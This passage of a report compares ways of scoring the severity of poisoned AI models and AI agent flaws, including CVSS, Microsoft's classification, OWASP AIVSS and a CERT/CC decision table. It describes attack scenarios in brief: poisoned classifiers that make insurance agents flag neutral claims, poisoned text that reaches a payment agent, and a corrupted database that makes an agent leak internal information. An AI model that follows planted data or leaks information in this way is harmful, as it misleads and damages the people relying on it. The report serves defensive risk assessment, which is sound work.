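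This is weaker evidence against CVSS than it seems, because the same model produced both the low scores and the suspicious verdicts, and it may have chosen poor CVSS values. The results also depend heavily on the judging model. In one comparison, the share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95% across four models. On the project's public leaderboard, the average CVSS score ranged from 0.52 to 3.35 across judges, though they rated different numbers of skills.

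The judge can also score too high. It gave 10.0 to windows-control, a skill with 42 installations that automates a Windows desktop. The values behind that score include active exploitation, which a model that only reads files cannot observe.

### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft avoids most of these choices by asking what the model is for. Its Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems, which its security response team uses to rank reported flaws, has an entry called "Model Poisoning or Data Poisoning". The entry covers tampering with a model's architecture, training code, training settings or training data, and it has two severity levels:

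| Use of the affected model | Severity |
|---|---|
| Makes decisions that affect other users, or generates content shown directly to them | Critical |
| Makes decisions that affect only the attacker, or generates content shown only to the attacker | Low |

The number of poisoned examples, whether 60 or 60,000, does not affect the level, although Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. This entry does not cover editing the weights after training, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration. Microsoft assesses such cases under its older categories, such as tampering.

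Microsoft's classification ranks poisoning above membership inference, the reverse of their order by CVSS score in the 56-attack study. Microsoft rates membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, as Moderate at most, and only when the data is confidential. In the study, the group made up mostly of membership inference attacks had the highest average CVSS score, a point above poisoning. Microsoft's order seems more sensible for a model that makes important decisions, because a wrong decision usually does more harm than revealing that one record was in a dataset.

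But the entry has only two levels, so it can't rank most of the cases a company will face. A hospital's triage model and a photo company's search tool both serve people other than the attacker, so poisoning either one is Critical. The entry works better as a first filter to separate models that only the attacker uses from models that other people depend on. A team would then have to rank the second group by the decisions that depend on each model.

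The levels are also fairly recent. An earlier guide to AI threats for Microsoft's engineers (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) described data poisoning and attacks on shared models but gave no severity for either. Microsoft (2023) presented the new classification as an update to its existing one, since older categories already covered many flaws in AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that AI still lacks a widely accepted standard for categorising its weaknesses, so other organisations have no common list to adopt instead.

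### In defence of CVSS

CVSS was never presented as a measure of risk, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan used only its Base metrics, omitting the Environmental metrics that adapt a score to a particular organisation.

The Environmental metrics can separate the hospital from the photo company. Suppose both start from the 5.3 for a difficult attack with a high integrity impact. The hospital declares that integrity matters more than usual, and the photo company that it matters less, so the integrity weight of 0.56 becomes 0.84 for one and 0.28 for the other:

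Hospital: 6.42 × 0.84 + 1.620 = 7.013, which rounds up to 7.1

Photo company: 6.42 × 0.28 + 1.620 = 3.418, which rounds up to 3.5

The same poisoning is now High for one organisation and Low for the other. Either organisation can also replace a Base value that doesn't fit its system. If the hospital retrains automatically on every new version of the data, it can change Attack Complexity to Low and User Interaction to None, which raises its score to 9.3. Version 4.0 also lets an organisation record that a failure in a connected system could injure people, which would have helped with the poisoned clinical models.

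Intigriti, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, argues that CVSS is the right tool for many AI security findings. For harmful or misleading output that doesn't fit confidentiality, integrity or availability, it recommends a custom scale based on the worst outcomes for the particular customer. Poisoning partly fits both cases, because changing the training data is a clear breach of integrity but the harm usually comes from the model's later output or actions.

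Researchers have also questioned the design of the equation, and NIST (2022) examined whether version 3 reflects the expert opinion of the people who maintain it. For a poisoned dataset, the values entered into the equation are a bigger concern than its design. The Environmental metrics help only if somebody knows what the model does and takes the time to set them. The publisher of a public dataset often doesn't know who has trained on it, so it can't set these metrics for its users. Even with every metric set, the score doesn't account for how many other models were trained on the data or how long retraining will take, which are two of the facts that matter most for poisoned data.

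## A scoring system made for AI agents: OWASP AIVSS

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a CVSS score according to how much freedom and power an AI agent has, whereas the Environmental metrics adjust the score to an organisation's needs. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, which appears to be the latest release, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

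Under OWASP's working definition, an agent pursues goals, plans, and acts through outside tools, using memory and context. AIVSS is based on the idea that these abilities multiply the harm from an ordinary flaw. OWASP gives the example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

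### The ten factors

An assessor rates ten properties at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in tests or non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language used for looking things up | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
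| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Partial logs or "black box" reasoning | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions |
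| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles freely while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes |

### The equation

The ratings go into two formulas:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor sum ÷ 10) × ThM

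AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × Mitigation factor

- CVSS is the flaw's Base score under version 4.0. OWASP does not accept scores from version 3.1.
- Factor sum is the total of the ten ratings, from 0 to 10.
- ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
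- AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount that the agent's properties add to the CVSS score.
- Mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has tested and can enforce. The default is 1.00.

AIVSS rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS. AARS fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so a low CVSS score can rise much further than a score of 9.

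### OWASP's supply-chain example

AIVSS comes with a list of ten agent risks, separate from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and OWASP works through one scenario for each. In the scenario for Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Risk, a state-backed attacker uses a false account to contribute to an open-source library for building agents. When an agent starts, the library runs the attacker's code, which takes over the machine.

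OWASP gives this a CVSS score of 9.3, with the same metric values that GitHub chose for the PyTorch loader flaw. It rates autonomy, tools, non-determinism, opacity, identity and multi-agent at 1, persistence at 0.5, and the other three at 0. The calculation is then:

Factor sum = 6 × 1 + 0.5 = 6.5

AARS = (10 − 9.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.441

AIVSS = (9.3 + 0.441) × 1.00 = 9.741, which rounds to 9.7

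This puts supply chain in joint third place:

| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain and dependencies | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
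| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Supply chain ranks high because of its CVSS score, since its factor sum is tied for the lowest. Only cascading failures and identity impersonation change places from the CVSS order in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP says that amplification can significantly reshuffle it. Amplification mainly narrows the range of scores. The CVSS scores span 7.3 points and all four severity bands, while the AIVSS scores span 2.9 points, and seven of the ten are Critical.

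Each score describes a single scenario, so the table is weak evidence about the risks in general. OWASP's other rankings differ from it. Supply chain comes eighth in the main list, which OWASP says experts ordered from most to least severe. It came around the middle in a December 2025 survey of the project's contributors. Goal manipulation has the lowest score in the table but was among the top three in the survey.

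The example also shows that assessors can read the factors as describing either the agent or the attack. The rubric describes the agent, but OWASP rates language at 0 because natural language plays no part in the attack, even though it may well drive the agent. OWASP also rates self-modification at 0, although a separate table lists it among the three factors that particularly amplify supply-chain risk.

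If a team rates each agent once, applies those ratings to all of that agent's flaws, and uses the same two multipliers for each flaw, AIVSS cannot reverse the flaws' CVSS order. The formula raises lower scores more, but never past the higher ones. AIVSS can then help the team compare flaws in different agents, but not decide which flaw in one agent to fix first.

### Which inputs move the score

The effect of each input depends on the starting CVSS score. The table below shows what happens when one input at a time is changed in two of OWASP's examples. In the memory example, a disgruntled employee corrupts a database that a public-relations AI agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information.

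| Change | Supply chain (CVSS 9.3) | Memory manipulation (CVSS 5.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| CVSS score one point lower | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| One factor lowered from 1 to 0 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| All ten factors at 0 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| All ten factors at 1 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Threat multiplier 0.50 (theoretical) | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Threat multiplier 1.00 (attacked) | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Mitigation factor 0.83 (partial) | 8.1 | 7.4 |
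| Mitigation factor 0.67 (strong) | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The mitigation factor affects the score more than any other single input because it multiplies the whole score. With strong mitigation, no score can exceed 6.7, so every flaw is rated Medium or Low. With partial mitigation, no flaw can be rated Critical.

OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", but strong mitigation can bring the result below it. Spektion, a security vendor, gives the example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and a factor sum of 7.0, which scores 7.2 with partial mitigation. With strong mitigation it would score 5.8, below its CVSS score. A good defence can justify the lower score, but the team has to be sure it works against this particular attack.

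Assessors may disagree about how strong a defence is. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. Their ratings matched for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. Most disagreements were about controls that were documented but could not be shown to be enforced. Assessors using AIVSS could easily disagree in the same way about whether a mitigation is partial or strong, although the study did not test AIVSS. In the supply-chain example, each step on the mitigation scale moves the result into a different severity band.

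OWASP replies that assessors should assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate something better, and that 0.67 is a provisional value it will adjust as organisations report results. This default guards against overconfidence, but the designers chose the current numbers by agreement rather than by measuring how much damage defences prevent.

Evidence of active attacks adds little to a vulnerability's score, at most 0.3 points more than a published exploit does. OWASP argues that the difference is negligible for agents, because many exploits are plain text that needs no programming and attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working attack. This is reasonable for a malicious instruction typed into a chat window, but it fits data poisoning less well, because the attacker still has to get the data into a training set and wait for somebody to train on it.

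### A poisoned model in a classifier and in an agent

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, but poisoning has no settled CVSS score, as the scores in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study showed. In one of OWASP's supply-chain scenarios, an attacker replaces a model that classifies the tone of text with a poisoned copy, and insurance AI agents that use it then treat neutral claims as fraudulent whenever certain phrases appear. OWASP gives no score for this scenario or for any other case of altered weights or training data.

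The worked examples in AIVSS suggest three different starting scores. Poisoned models appear under both supply chain (9.3) and goal manipulation (2.1), while corrupted data that an agent looks up falls under memory manipulation (5.8). The 9.3 is too high for poisoned weights because it assumes that the attacker's code takes over the machine. For a flaw that destroys only integrity and is as easy as possible to exploit, CVSS 4.0 gives 8.7 and CVSS 3.1 gives 7.5.

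Suppose a company uses one poisoned model in two systems. The first is an offline classifier that sorts archived documents for a person to review. It has no tools or memory, so its only rating above 0 is 0.5 for opacity. The second is an agent that reads invoices and pays them. It gets 1 for autonomy, tools, language and non-determinism, and 0.5 for context, opacity, persistence and multi-agent, a total of 6.0. With the default multipliers, the scores are:

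| CVSS starting point | Offline classifier | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 (OWASP's malicious library) | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| 8.7 (total loss of integrity, easy attack) | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| 5.8 (OWASP's corrupted database) | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 2.1 (OWASP's goal manipulation) | 2.5 | 6.7 |

The agent always scores higher than the classifier when both start from the same score, which is what AIVSS is meant to achieve. But if one analyst starts the classifier at 8.7 and another starts the agent at 2.1, the classifier scores more than two points higher, even though it cannot spend money. The power to make payments adds only 0.7 points to a starting score of 8.7, because that score is already close to the maximum of 10.

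The 8.7 score is the most sensible starting point if the company updates the model automatically and relies heavily on its answers. An analyst can lower it where the attack is harder to carry out, but should start from the same score for both systems unless the attack differs.

AIVSS can also count the same harm twice. OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach when they rate the CVSS impact on other systems. The factors for tools and multi-agent coordination then raise the score again for much the same reach. In the tool-misuse example, access to internal development tools raises both the CVSS impact and the tools rating. For a poisoned model, it is cleaner to use CVSS for the damage to the model's own answers and the factors for the agent's reach.

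OWASP's advice on interpreting the score is more useful for poisoning than the score itself. When most of the score comes from AARS, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or requiring human approval, rather than concentrating on a patch. Poisoned weights usually have no patch, so such restrictions are often the only quick remedy. However, they lower the score only slightly. If the company starts from 5.8, requires a person to approve every payment and restricts the agent's tools, autonomy falls to 0 and tools to 0.5. The score drops only from 8.2 to 7.6, even though human approval might prevent most of the losses. The company could also claim strong mitigation, but that would count the approval step twice.

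### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank findings but do not measure the distance between them. The increase in harm from 5 to 6 may differ from the increase from 9 to 10. Users should therefore not average scores, and should treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equally urgent because both are Critical.

The same objection applies to the inputs. A rating of 1 for autonomy means more autonomy than 0.5, but nothing shows that it means twice as much, or that a point for autonomy is worth the same as a point for language. Yet the formula adds the ratings and multiplies the total by a distance on the CVSS scale, which is also ordinal.

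The value assigned to the middle level can change which system ranks first. Suppose one agent has six ratings of 0.5, another has two ratings of 1, and all their other ratings are 0. Their factor sums are 3.0 and 2.0, so the first agent scores higher if their CVSS scores are the same. If the designers had set the middle level at 0.3, the sums would be 1.8 and 2.0, and the order would reverse. Both values lie between none and full, and OWASP gives no evidence that 0.5 is better.

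Under OWASP's rule, a difference between two scores is meaningful only if they fall in different severity bands, so small changes near a boundary can matter more than larger ones within a band. In the memory example, moving from a published exploit to active attacks raises the score from 8.9 to 9.0, which puts it in a higher band. Scores of 9.2 and 10.0 are further apart but share a band, so the rule gives that difference no weight.

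OWASP defends the design by citing a survey of its contributors. The average ratings of the ten risks differed by no more than 31% of the available range, which OWASP takes as a sign that the risks are closely connected and justify a "weighted, multi-factor" score. But the equation gives all ten factors equal weight. The small spread could also mean that the contributors found it hard to say which risks were worse. OWASP calls the survey external validation, but the respondents had contributed to the project.

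### Agreement between raters

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested whether different people reach the same AIVSS result. It examines the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents buy things for their users. One rater scored 48 threats. Eight other people from universities and industry then rated 25 of these between them. They supplied the CVSS values and the ten factor ratings, and the researchers calculated the scores.

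Of 120 ratings, 111 (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the original rater's. Pairs of raters scoring the same threat agreed on the band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80, but with only 25 threats the plausible range ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

These results are good, but they are for version 0.5, an earlier formula that averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. The researchers fixed both multipliers, so raters did not have to judge how strong the mitigations were. Raters practised on two examples first and had extra rules for two of the factors. No published test of version 0.8 has turned up.

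The change of formula can change a threat's severity rating. One threat in the study involves poisoned text that reaches a shopping agent before it draws up a payment. Its CVSS score of 8.3 and factor sum of 6.5 gave 7.2 (High) under version 0.5. The same numbers give 9.4 (Critical) under version 0.8, although the two versions' lists of factors differ slightly. Another threat, the substitution of an unverified language model, did not reach High in any of the study's system designs. High agreement shows that people can apply a rubric consistently, but it doesn't show which formula ranks the threats correctly.

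### A decision table for agents

OWASP says it is also developing a version of SSVC for agents, to use alongside the scores. A draft has appeared on a site run by the CERT Coordination Center. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* uses three questions. The first is whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. The second is how independent the agent is. A Copilot works under close human oversight and cannot run code, a Specialist has considerable freedom in one area, and a Prime Mover has broad freedom and can direct other systems. The third is how far the damage could spread. The damage is Contained if it affects one user or a minor system, Significant if it affects a major business function, and Critical if it threatens the whole organisation or could physically harm people.

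The answers lead to one of four actions, from Defer to Immediate:

| Exploitation | Agent | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| None known | Specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| None known | Prime Mover | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Public method | Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
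| Public method | Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle |
| Public method | Prime Mover | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Copilot | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Specialist | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active | Prime Mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

For poisoning, this has two advantages over the score: it needs no CVSS starting point, and it accounts directly for physical harm. A hospital's triage model with no tools would get almost no uplift from AIVSS. In the table it counts as a Copilot with Critical impact, so a suspected poisoning is rated Out-of-Cycle, meaning action outside the normal cycle, and a confirmed one is rated Immediate. The payment agent, a Specialist with Significant impact, would get the same ratings. The offline document classifier would be Scheduled.

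Evidence of attack also matters much more here than in the score, because it can change the action rather than just add a tenth of a point. But the draft defines active exploitation by credible public reporting. A hospital's private discovery of 60 altered labels would not meet that definition, so the hospital should treat its own confirmed evidence as active exploitation.

The draft is far from finished, and its introduction is still a placeholder. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends working out an agent's level from three further tables and reviewing it when the system changes, not for every flaw. An agent with limited power to act still counts as a Prime Mover if it adapts to a wide range of inputs and its behaviour is hard to trace, which makes little sense. Earlier SSVC trees had similar problems at first. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a pilot test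 on a small set of CVEs that led to several changes, and the agent tables need to be tested and revised in the same way.

Using a score and a decision table together may also produce conflicting advice. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* sorted the results of CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's Exploitability Index into categories and found little or no agreement between them. A team that adopts both forms of AIVSS should decide in advance which one sets the deadline. For a poisoned model, the decision table is the better choice because it gives answers that are easier to explain and relies less on an uncertain starting score.

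Neither form can rank a dataset that nobody has used yet, because both assess an agent. Once several models have been trained on the dataset, a team would have to assess each system separately and act on the most urgent result. Neither form accounts for retraining time, so two systems with the same result may need different plans. If one can return to a clean model in an hour and the other needs weeks of retraining, the team should restrict the second system's powers straight away.
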